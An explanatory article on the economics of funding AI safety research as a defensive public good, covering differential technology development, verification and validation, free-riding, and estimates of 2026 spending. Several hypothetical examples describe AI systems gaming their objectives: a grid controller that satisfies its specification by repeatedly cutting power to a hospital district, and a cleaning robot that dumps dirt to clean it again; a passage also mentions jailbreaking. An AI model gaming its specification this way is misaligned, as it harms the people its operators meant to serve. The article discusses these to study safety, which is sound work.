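# AI safety research as a defensive technology: the case for funding verification, validation and defensive AI as public goods

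## What does it mean to fund AI safety research as a defensive technology?

AI safety research is technical work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or unintended goals. In alignment research, a large part of the field, researchers try to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Other researchers look for flaws in finished systems, or for ways to keep people in charge of AI systems. A defensive technology, broadly defined, is one that mainly prevents or limits harm, such as a vaccine, a sprinkler or a program that detects intruders on a computer network. Funding AI safety research as a defensive technology means treating it as protection that a society buys, and comparing it with other protection the same money could buy, such as pandemic preparedness.

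The case for funding AI safety research as a defensive technology rests partly on economics and partly on timing. The protection it provides is often a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and that it is hard to exclude anyone. The researcher Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, counts safety and security among the public goods that are often undersupplied. The argument about timing needs a longer introduction because much of the vocabulary comes from it.

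### Getting protection to arrive first

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, even if it is banned, because the world contains many independent powers with limited means of watching one another. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons.

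In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen argues that Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since people are right to fit locks even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar. Even if he is right, the order in which technologies arrive still matters. Anders Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that there was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that the opposite order would have spared the New World its massive pandemics. Today, nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break most current codes, but the threat is foreseeable, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are trying to put quantum-resistant encryption in place first.

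Sandberg also co-wrote *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which turned Bostrom's few paragraphs into a framework. Sandbrink and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and companies to consider technologies together and make use of the ways some reduce the risks of others. In their summary of the paper, they contrast "risk-increasing" technologies with three helpful kinds. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing it, and substitutes deliver similar benefits with less risk.

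To keep these apart, suppose a utility puts an AI controller in charge of a regional power grid. The controller decides second by second which plants produce more, which lines carry the current and, in an emergency, which districts lose power.

| Kind of technology | What happens to the risky technology | Examples from Sandberg | For the grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Someone modifies it | Carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants; use-control locks on nuclear weapons | Training methods and checks that keep the controller from issuing dangerous commands |
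| Defensive (narrow sense) | It stays as it is, and the harm shrinks | Seat belts and airbags | Breakers that isolate a failing district |
| Substitute | Something less risky takes its place | Clean energy instead of fossil fuels | A conventional control program with simple fixed rules |

AI safety research mostly falls in the top row, so it is a defensive technology only in the broad sense given at the start, not in the narrow sense. The boundary isn't sharp, since Sandberg lists crumple zones as defensive even though a crumple zone is part of the car. But the difference matters when someone compares alignment research with a vaccine.

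Unlike a vaccine, which protects whoever takes it and leaves the virus unchanged, an alignment method protects people only if developers build it into their systems. Its value therefore depends on the cooperation of the people who make the dangerous technology. Nielsen calls a related difficulty the stability problem: solving alignment for one AI system does not solve it for the systems that an enemy builds. Sandberg argues that safety technology often does little when it comes late. He recalls that the US government ordered use-control locks for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but a resentful military stalled for years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. Because safety research involves work on the dangerous technology itself, it can also make that technology more powerful or more attractive to buyers. A resulting gain in a system's general power is called a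 capability spillover. Vaccine research has no obvious counterpart to this, or at least a much weaker one.

Sandberg nonetheless treats AI as a case where the approach is "very clear". He thinks disaster would be likely if powerful AI came before any method for making it safe, so the methods should come first. But he also expects the approach to work best where a protective technology has direct effects that people can evaluate, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. AI is among the most general-purpose technologies, so it may be clear that safety methods should come first but unclear how any particular project would affect that order.

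### Verification, validation and the 2015 agenda

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out a research agenda for AI partly in terms that software engineers had long used for checking their programs. This agenda grew out of a conference in 2015, first appeared in *AI Magazine* that year, and became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It divides research on reliable AI into four areas, and a plain question sums up each of them (the questions in quotation marks are the agenda's own):

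- Verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: can an outsider manipulate the system on purpose?
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

All of this requires a specification, an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. For the grid controller, the specification might require that the frequency of the current stay within a narrow band and that no line carry more than its rated load. Verification checks, by proof or by test, that the controller meets this specification. Russell and his co-authors mainly mean proof, and the theorem to be proved has the general form that if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$. On the grid, $\phi$ might state that demand never jumps by more than a fixed amount within a minute and that no more than one line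 fails at a time, while $\psi$ consists of the limits on frequency and load.

A controller with such a proof can still black out a city. If a storm brings down three lines at once, $\phi$ is false and the theorem no longer applies. Even if every assumption holds, the controller could keep the frequency steady by cutting power to the same hospital district every cold evening. It would still meet its specification, because $\psi$ includes no requirement about hospitals.

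Validation looks for that last kind of error by checking whether the specification captures what people need in real use (the agenda's term is "validity"). Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. They also explain that proof can't establish that a specification is right, because a proof needs two formal statements and nobody has written down "desirable" or "beneficial" as a formal statement separate from the specification itself. So a utility can prove that its controller satisfies $\psi$, but it has to rely on trials, expert review and complaints from the hospital to judge whether $\psi$ is what the city needs.

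Mathematical proof has worked for some ordinary software. The agenda cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose makers proved that it meets a formal specification. AI systems are harder to verify because they often learn their behaviour and act in surroundings that the designer only partly knows. *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey on research priorities for AI reliability and security, still included formal verification of AI systems among its research areas.

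Security on the power grid includes guarding against an intruder who could send the controller false sensor readings, making it react to a surge that isn't happening. Control requires that human operators have a way to take over, with enough time and information to do so effectively.

Defensive AI is AI that protects third parties. The utility might run a separate AI program that watches its network for intruders, or one that searches its software for flaws and repairs them before an attacker finds them. The households that keep their electricity as a result have bought no AI and may not know that any is involved. The 2015 agenda already mentioned intrusion detection and the search for exploitable code as uses of machine learning. AI safety research makes the controller itself less dangerous, whereas defensive AI uses an AI system to protect against dangers from elsewhere, so a funder could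 well support one and not the other.

Resilience is the ability of a society to withstand and recover from harm. For a power grid, it means generators in hospitals, spare transformers, and crews who know how to restart the grid by hand. These help whether the blackout began with a bad specification, a hacker or a storm, so they appeal to anyone unsure where the trouble will come from.

### What a funder compares

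Governments, foundations and companies all pay for work of this kind. Governments often do so through research agencies. The US military's agency, DARPA, has funded high-assurance software and a programme called Safe Genes for controlling and reversing gene editing. Foundations and private donors can fund work that has no customer or government backing. *My techno-optimism* (2023), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes one such fund, Balvi, which began with an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency and backs open-source tools against airborne disease. Companies pay for research that makes their own products safe enough to sell.

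These funders don't have to agree with one another. Sandberg argues that this is an advantage, because a worthwhile protective project goes ahead as long as one funder recognises its value, even if all the others mistakenly pass. But he also notes that if many parties independently judge a project that is in fact harmful, the most optimistic of them is likely to go ahead with it. A safety project with a large capability spillover would be such a case.

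A portfolio of risk-reducing investments is a set of projects that a funder chooses together because the value of each depends on the others. A proof about the grid controller is only as reliable as its assumptions, so funding intrusion detection covers some of the risks the proof leaves open. If every hospital already has a generator, a further check on the controller saves fewer lives. A funder therefore learns less from asking whether AI safety research is valuable than from estimating three narrower quantities.

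Marginal return is the benefit from the next dollar spent, as distinct from the average benefit of all dollars spent. Suppose, for illustration, that the first million dollars spent on testing the controller prevents ten blackouts, the second prevents four, and the third prevents one. The average is five blackouts prevented per million dollars, but a fourth million will probably prevent less than one. A funder who wants the most protection should compare that marginal return with the marginal return on generators or vaccines.

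Tractability is how much a problem shrinks when more money or effort goes into it. Returns don't always decline from the start. Sandberg distinguishes fields where the largest gains come early, as they often do in research, from technologies that need heavy investment before they improve much. Solar panels needed years of expensive support, and their price then fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped. A funder who had judged solar power by its early returns would have dropped it. Whether alignment research follows the same pattern is an empirical question.

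The counterfactual value of a grant is how much better the outcome is than it would have been without the grant. If the utility would have paid for the tests anyway because it fears lawsuits over blackouts, a foundation that pays for them saves the utility money without benefiting the city.

Russell and his co-authors made a simpler argument in the 2015 agenda, by analogy with home insurance. The probability of very capable AI need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment in making AI robust, they wrote, just as a homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never come. They added that confident dismissals have a poor record, citing Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. This is a good argument for spending something, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend, or whether the next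 dollar should go to AI or to vaccines, since a pandemic is a non-negligible risk too.

### Whether "defensive" describes a technology or its use

Buterin's essay sets out a programme for defensive technology called d/acc, or defensive acceleration, where the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He credits the underlying idea to the literature on differential technology development. He thinks some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that societies stay freer where defence is easy. His favourite example is Switzerland, with its mountains. He sorts defences into four fields: physical infrastructure, biology, cybersecurity and the protection of public information. Unlike Bostrom, he also says a defence should not give more power to a central authority, because central authorities are often a source of danger too.

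Buterin focuses almost entirely on speeding up good technology, whereas Bostrom also wanted to slow down bad technology. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin said the objection he found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, nobody will finish building the defences in time, so someone must also slow the dangerous work. He partly agreed. He favoured legal liability for harm, and said that if he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99% for a year or two.

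He is relaxed about borderline cases, noting that freedom remains a useful idea even though people argue endlessly about which policies increase it. Nielsen is much less comfortable. Many analysts held that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles, though it looked purely defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might give companies and governments power over individual minds. Even vaccines can help an attacker who immunises his own side first, though Nielsen thinks that on balance they clearly protect. He is bothered most that well-informed people often deny there is any ambiguity and then give opposite answers.

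What counts as defensive technology can change a lot, as Bostrom's original paper shows. In 2002 he listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies "especially worth promoting", because he thought it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. He also listed surveillance. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He wonders whether the label just follows whatever danger people are talking about at the time. He considers this vagueness a practical problem because funders now give out money under the label. He advises having independent judges from different backgrounds keep re-evaluating whether a line of work is actually protective. He has no such worry about flame-retardant building materials or aircraft safety, where the effects are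 already visible.

The post *Beyond Defensive Technology* traces the problem to the word "defensive". It says defensive technologies preserve the status quo by securing it against change, detecting threats to it, or restoring it after a disturbance. Their value therefore depends on what they preserve and for whom. The post's main example is robustness research, a central part of AI safety research that makes AI models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their rules. This keeps criminals from misusing the models, but it would also help a dictator whose monitoring software citizens want to disable.

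Research that keeps the grid controller from misreading a faulty sensor guards against accidents, and it's hard to think of a government under which that would be bad. Research that makes the controller resist manipulation strengthens whoever writes its specification. If that is a regime that cuts power to rebellious districts, the same proof that protected the hospital also ensures that the cuts are carried out. Buterin's idea of a tilt therefore seems about right for protection against accidents and natural hazards, where whether a technology is defensive depends mostly on the technology itself. For protection against human opponents, a funder also has to ask who will operate the system and who could make them stop.

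## Is AI safety research a public good?

A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from using it. Whiteside (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, which warns every passing ship. Whether something is a public good doesn't depend on who owns it. A bed in a state hospital meets neither condition, because it holds one patient at a time and the hospital can turn people away.

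The two tests together give four kinds of good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions, illustrates them with international examples. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good because it is both rival and excludable. A satellite network is a club good because its owners can keep people out, but one more user doesn't reduce what the others get. Fish in the ocean are a common good because anyone can catch them, but each catch leaves fewer for others. A stable climate is a public good because it is neither rival nor excludable.

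AI safety research produces too many different things for one of these labels to fit them all. Five typical outputs come out as follows.

| Output | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published method | No | No | Public |
| An open verification tool | No, although its maintainers have limited time | No, unless they switch to paid licences | Public, or club under a licence |
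| An independent evaluation | Not the verdict, but the test questions wear out | Not once the evaluator publishes the verdict | Public, or club if only subscribers see it |
| A company's private safeguard | Yes, since every check takes computing power | Yes | Ordinary product |
| A patch for widely used software | No | Not if anyone can download it | Public, or club if it goes only to paying customers |

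In several rows, the answer depends on whether the owner restricts access. A program that checks whether a power-grid controller meets its specification is a public good if its makers give it away, but not if they sell licences. A public good can still be expensive to use. Anyone may read a paper on a safer training method, but trying the method takes computing power and specialists, which Blomquist and colleagues point out are both rival and excludable. A patch has to be tested and installed by the owners of each machine. Attackers can also study the patch to find the flaw it repairs, so owners who install it late may be less safe for a while after its release.

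Evaluations are the odd case, because using a test can destroy it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems), treats a well-made benchmark as a public good that the market will undersupply. But a benchmark loses value when systems improve, and also when its questions leak into the data that developers train on. In simplified notation, the paper's model is

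$$V_{\text{next}} = (1-d)\,V_{\text{now}} + R$$

where $V$ is the benchmark's validity. The share $d$ that it loses each period rises as AI systems become more capable and as more of the questions leak. The renewal term $R$ grows when expert evaluators are easier to find, when somebody invests more in new questions, and when the benchmark's makers are more accountable. If a benchmark loses 40% of its validity a year, somebody has to replace that 40% every year just to keep it as good as it was. So this is a public good with a running cost, and a one-off grant won't sustain it. The model also implies that evaluators should publish their procedures and keep live questions secret. That conclusion follows from what the paper assumes about the direction of each effect, and the paper doesn't estimate how large the effects are.

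A company can sell a safeguard as an ordinary product, but the safeguard may also protect people who aren't its customers. Suppose a company's filter stops its chatbot from helping somebody make a weapon. The company can refuse to run the filter for anyone who doesn't pay, but it can't exclude the people the weapon would have killed from the filter's protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap: when an AI system makes intimate imagery of someone without consent, the victim suffers harm that isn't reflected in the cost of developing the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value of what it adds. The competing firms generally invest more than would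 maximise the industry's profit. Competition therefore leads firms to fund some safety, so it would be a mistake to call all of it a public good.

### How much of a public good to buy

Passing both tests doesn't make something worth its price. The economist Paul Samuelson supplied the missing condition in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Buyers of an ordinary product each keep buying until one more unit is worth only what it costs them. With a public good everybody uses the same unit, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them, and society should keep buying until that sum equals the cost of the next unit:

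$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} MB_i(q) = MC(q)$$

Here $MB_i(q)$ is the benefit to user $i$ of one more unit when there are already $q$ units, and $MC(q)$ is the cost of that unit.

Suppose a verification tool costs $20 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of 100 firms. No firm will pay for it alone, because that firm would lose $19 million. But the tool is worth $100 million in total, so leaving it undeveloped forgoes a net gain of $80 million. An upgrade that costs another $20 million and adds $300,000 of value per firm is worth $30 million, so it should go ahead. A further upgrade that costs the same but adds only $100,000 per firm is worth $10 million and should not go ahead, even though it would be just as much a public good as the original tool.

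The firms could split the cost of the original tool, each paying $200,000 for something worth $1 million. However, a firm that expects the others to go ahead regardless can free-ride by keeping its $200,000 and using the tool anyway. If enough firms reason this way, nobody develops the tool. Firms have no temptation to free-ride if each believes that the project will fail without its own contribution. Organisers of joint projects try to create that belief by collecting pledges that bind only once they add up to the full cost.

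Undersupply also depends on how unevenly the benefits are spread. If the tool were worth $25 million to one large firm, that firm would pay the whole $20 million and let the other 99 use it free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might be such members in AI safety, supplying it for their own reasons and benefiting everyone.

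A real funder can't look up the figures in Samuelson's sum and would have to ask the firms. Firms have a reason to understate the tool's value if they will be charged in proportion to their answers, and to overstate it if they expect a government to pay. The $100 million also counts only the value to firms. If the tool prevents blackouts, its value to households belongs in the sum too, and for research on severe accidents the households' share could easily be the largest.

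### Best effort, summed effort and the weakest link

When the benefits cross borders, it matters how individual contributions combine. The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods in this way in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, and AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied his scheme to AI. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the efforts of $n$ countries or companies, the protection $G$ that everyone gets is

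- for a best-effort good, $G=\max(x_1,\dots,x_n)$;
- for a summed-effort good, $G=x_1+\dots+x_n$;
- for a weakest-link good, $G=\min(x_1,\dots,x_n)$.

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-effort good, since one successful mission saves the whole planet and the second-best rocket adds nothing. AI Impacts classifies the technical problem of making very capable AI safe the same way. Blomquist and colleagues put fundamental advances in formal verification in the same category, and conclude that funders should concentrate resources on key problems while ensuring that the solutions can spread. But nobody knows in advance which project will produce the discovery, so funders have reason to back several approaches even if only one will matter.

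Anomaly (2009), discussing Barrett's work in *Book Review*, explains that best-effort goods tend to be undersupplied because each government would rather another one paid. This happens even though these goods are supposed to be the easy ones to supply, since a large country may gain enough to pay the full cost itself. AI poses a further problem because companies now lead its development, and a company captures a much smaller share of the benefits of a safe world than a large country does. AI Impacts was considering a future in which governments led.

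Limiting climate change is a summed-effort good: the result depends on the total cut in emissions, not much on who makes the cuts, so small countries can stay out without ruining it. Finding and repairing flaws in shared software is similar, because each repair adds some protection. Blomquist and colleagues also put common standards for assessing safety in this category, and warn that developers may move to wherever the rules are lightest unless participation is broad. Barrett contrasts two treaties on such goods. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, once enough others had joined, and it worked. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only 38 wealthy countries and let the rest benefit without cutting their own emissions. Anomaly adds that Montreal's goal was easier to achieve, because substitutes for the chemicals were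 cheap.

Polio eradication is a weakest-link good, since a single country that fails to contain the virus can spread it back to all the others. One careless AI developer could likewise undo the work of careful ones. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster and a tenth has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster per year is about 10.8%. Halving the risk at all nine careful developers lowers that chance to 10.4%, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to 5.9%. Even a very effective safety method can therefore do little to reduce the total risk if only the careful developers adopt it.

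Research can still help when the weakest link sets the level of safety. Anomaly's point about cheap substitutes applies here too, because a cheap and easy safety method gives a reluctant developer less reason to refuse it and makes it easier for governments to require it. A funder worried about the weakest link would favour tools that a small company can run without specialists, and would pay for adoption as well as discovery.

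Barrett uses another class, mutual restraint, for goods that exist only as long as everyone refrains from doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. Mutual restraint needs no financing but is hard to enforce. AI Impacts counts avoiding a race to build superhuman AI as such a good, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model which suggests that safety research can't substitute for it. In the model, two profit-maximising firms develop AI while safety advances at its own fixed pace. Whenever capability gets ahead of safety, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If that risk rises in proportion to the gap, racing remains a possible outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. The model is stylised, but its result is evidence against the hope that enough spending on safety research would make restraint unnecessary.

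### Doubts about the label

Blomquist and colleagues think the public-good framework explains why markets may underprovide AI safety: the company pays the whole cost, but everybody benefits. They also think the framework can justify public investment and international coordination, though they offer a research agenda rather than particular policies. The work is conceptual and doesn't measure how much markets underprovide safety, and its 16 co-authors don't all endorse every point in it.

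Much of the study is about the risks of calling AI safety a public good. If AI safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may escape theirs. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their development, as many did in climate negotiations, where the eventual compromise gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Companies might invest less in safety research if they have to give the results away. Another concern in the study is that safety advances are often entangled with advances in capability, so that sharing one means sharing the other.

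The worry about responsibility is a fair warning about rhetoric but a weak economic argument. Clean air is a public good, and governments often make polluters pay for it. Who benefits from a good and who should pay for it are separate questions, and neither of the two tests prevents a government from charging the largest developers. The concern about private investment is harder to dismiss. In the worked example, suppose a company has privately developed a tool that gives it an advantage over its competitors. Forcing the company to release it without payment makes this tool available to everyone but may prevent the next one from being built.

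Anomaly raises a different objection. Barrett described the protection of human rights as a global public good because violations distress people everywhere. Anomaly replies that, by this reasoning, covering up a massacre would do as well as preventing it. He wants to distinguish outcomes that people everywhere actually desire from outcomes that are desirable according to some moral theory, and to apply the term only to the former. Avoiding a catastrophe that kills people in every country clearly qualifies. Research that makes a model obey its operator qualifies less obviously, since a dictator's subjects may have good reason not to want it. In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for AI safety to be recognized as a global public good. That description fits their concern with catastrophic risks but doesn't automatically extend to everything called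 AI safety.

### Spillovers and fixed costs

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a more detailed argument for undersupply. He examines why companies that develop the most advanced AI might take too little care, and finds two features of safety research that economists associate with underinvestment: the knowledge spills over to competitors, and much of the cost is fixed and must be paid before the company knows how much it will sell. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but states that it did not finance the research.

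The two features cause different problems. For example, a safety method might cost $30 million to develop and save $1 in expected accident costs per customer. A company with 100 million customers would develop it. But if ten companies have 10 million customers each, the method is worth only $10 million to each company, and none will develop it alone. This is a problem of fixed costs, and a market can sometimes solve it. An outside laboratory could develop the method and sell ten licences at $5 million each. But that works only if the laboratory can stop companies from copying the method without paying. Otherwise, nobody needs a licence and the laboratory can't recover its costs.

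Trout's concern is exploratory safety research, including attempts to build AI systems in fundamentally new ways that would be safe by design. Much other safety research makes small improvements to established techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies have refined that technique extensively because it makes their products better. Trout says we should "strongly suspect" that exploratory work is undersupplied. That wording seems about right, because the mechanism is well understood in theory but the evidence from other industries is mixed. One early study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, as the argument about fixed costs predicts, but later work contradicted it.

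### Should the government therefore pay?

When a public good is undersupplied, somebody, though not necessarily the government, has to collect money from the beneficiaries or change what companies gain by acting alone. Governments are good at collecting because they can tax people who would otherwise free ride. But there are several other ways to get the $20 million tool built, and some of them use no public money.

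A government could offer a prize of, say, $25 million to whoever first releases a tool that passes a stated set of checks. The public would pay only for success, and the sponsor wouldn't have to guess which team will manage it. Researchers would have to find funding in the meantime and trust the sponsor to pay. Barrett described this problem with vaccines in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), where companies hesitate to develop vaccines for poor countries because governments find it hard to commit to paying once the research is done. A prize also needs a clear condition for winning. "Prove this property of this program" would work, but "make advanced AI safe" would not, because nobody has a specification of safety that a judge could apply.

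Legal liability can increase demand for safety research by making companies pay for the harm their systems cause. The tool's value to each firm might rise from $1 million to $3 million, but that still isn't enough for any firm to buy it alone. Liability makes a company account for the harm it causes, but not for the benefit its research brings to competitors. It also does little where victims can't trace the harm to its source, or where the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Trout argues that if companies pay only when they fall below customary care, they and their insurers may prefer customary standards to stay low. He favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

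An industry consortium could collect $200,000 from each of the 100 firms. There are good precedents. American car insurers jointly finance an institute that rates vehicles for crash safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners of American nuclear plants set up a body that inspects every plant, because they realised that one bad accident would ruin everyone's reputation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, likewise identifies safety research that AI developers would benefit from sharing. But Trout regards such successful cooperation as an exception. Nuclear plant owners began cooperating only after a disaster and continued only under threat from a regulator, and he thinks the AI industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, is still far from comparable.

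A consortium also buys what its members want. That may be fine for a verification tool, but it's a poor way to fund independent evaluations. *The Benchmark Ceiling* shows in a simple model that firms gain from steering a benchmark towards questions on which they do well, and that they gain more as more depends on the scores. They can do this just by keeping a subject on which they do badly out of the test. So even if companies would pay the full cost of evaluations, there would be a case for funding them from elsewhere, or at least for passing the companies' money through a body they don't control.

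Trout himself proposes requiring the few developers at the frontier to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes, and forbidding them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse such a large and unfamiliar risk, so the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would have to make insurance companies pool the risk. Either way, a single insurer would probably cover the whole industry. It would profit from safety research whichever developer used the results, so the spillovers would stay inside the organisation that paid for the research. This is an elegant answer to the free-rider problem, but it depends on pricing disasters for which there are no loss records, and insurers have done badly with risks that nobody had thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout replies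 that governments didn't foresee those risks either.

A government can also create a public good through legislation. *Position* (2025) calls for a law requiring leading AI companies to release small models derived from their large ones, so that outside researchers could study them and develop safety methods that also work on the large models. By the paper's estimate, a company would need one extra training run to do this. If that is right, the law would be a cheap way to open up research that now happens in private, though the benefit depends on findings from small models holding for large ones.

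None of these arrangements deals well with exploratory research. A prize needs a definition of success, which may not exist until the research is done. Liability and consortia rely on what companies expect to gain, and companies can expect little from an idea that may take ten years and mostly help others. Trout concedes that even his industry-wide insurer would not finance speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' existing products, and he writes that public grants "remain essential". Philanthropists can also give grants, but they have less money than governments and no power to tax. National governments are better placed, but as Barrett notes, there is no world government to tax countries for a global public good, so each government is tempted, like the firms in the example, to let others pay. A country's willingness to fund exploratory safety research alone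 will depend on whether its share of the benefit covers the cost.

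## How much is spent on AI safety research, and how much would be justified?

There are no official accounts of spending on AI safety research, so a total for 2026 has to be estimated from foundations' announcements, government budgets and a few company disclosures. Foundations will probably give about $1 billion this year to reduce risks from AI, though much of that will fund work other than technical research. AI companies may spend a similar amount on their own safety research, but even Anthropic, which has disclosed its finances for a stock-market listing, gives no dollar figure.

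In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is often worthwhile, which is more than $310 billion for the United States alone. However, his calculation appears to mix two units of time, and using one unit throughout makes the answer depend much more on how large the risk is.

### What foundations give

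The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

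| Funder | Paid or directed | Planned or projected for 2026 | Why the figure needs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 46 AI grants listed by the summer, against 184 in all of 2025 | More than double its 2025 giving on AI | Some grants aren't public |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $177 million in the first half of 2026 | About $354 million if that pace holds | Most of it is other donors' money |
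| OpenAI Foundation | $130 million in grants by the summer | $1 billion | The plan also covers life sciences, economic work and community support |
| Macroscopic | No figure for 2026 | Up to $100 million | It also supports animal welfare, among other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30–40 million in a typical recent year | $20–40 million | It announces this year's grants between September and November |

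Actual payments can differ greatly from plans. By the summer, the OpenAI Foundation had announced grants worth about an eighth of what it plans to give in 2026. The table's Longview projection instead doubles the half-year increase in Longview's running total since 2018, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. If a few unusually large gifts in the spring drove that increase, the projection would be much too high.

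The same dollar can also appear in several rows. If a donor gives on Longview's advice, both may report the grant. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that plans to give about $20 million in its first round, gets its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund. Adding it to the table therefore risks counting Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money twice. Coefficient Giving likewise supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun making grants itself.

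Without Coefficient Giving, the table adds up to roughly $600 million for 2026. For the OpenAI Foundation, this counts only what it has announced so far. Including Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, would raise the total to around $1 billion or more, though removing overlaps would lower it. So $1 billion is a fair guess at the size of philanthropic giving, but it could easily be off by several hundred million dollars. Some of this money doesn't fund research. Coefficient Giving's AI grants also pay for training courses, events, shared offices, media and career changes, which may be good ways to reduce risk but don't test AI systems or develop new alignment methods.

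### What governments and companies spend

Government spending is harder to add up, because one budget often covers testing AI systems, advising ministers and paying for outside research. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute. In 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, whose backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Neither sum is a payment for 2026, and the second combines public, corporate and philanthropic money, so anyone adding up spending by sector could count it three times.

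The best evidence on company spending comes from Anthropic. Its draft prospectus doesn't disclose what it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, but the company has begun to publish how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. During one week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. The Indian Express describes it as safety's share of the research that AI systems carry out themselves, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research computing that such AI-driven research uses.

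The 6% allows a rough estimate in dollars. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculated from the filing that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million, or roughly $700 million a year. This assumes that one week in July was typical and that the two sources define research computing in the same way. Including salaries would raise the figure. But Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety, and some of it may be work that any company would do to make its product reliable.

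If that estimate is roughly right, a single company's spending on safety research is comparable to all foundation giving to reduce AI risk. The company's safety spending has probably risen since. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

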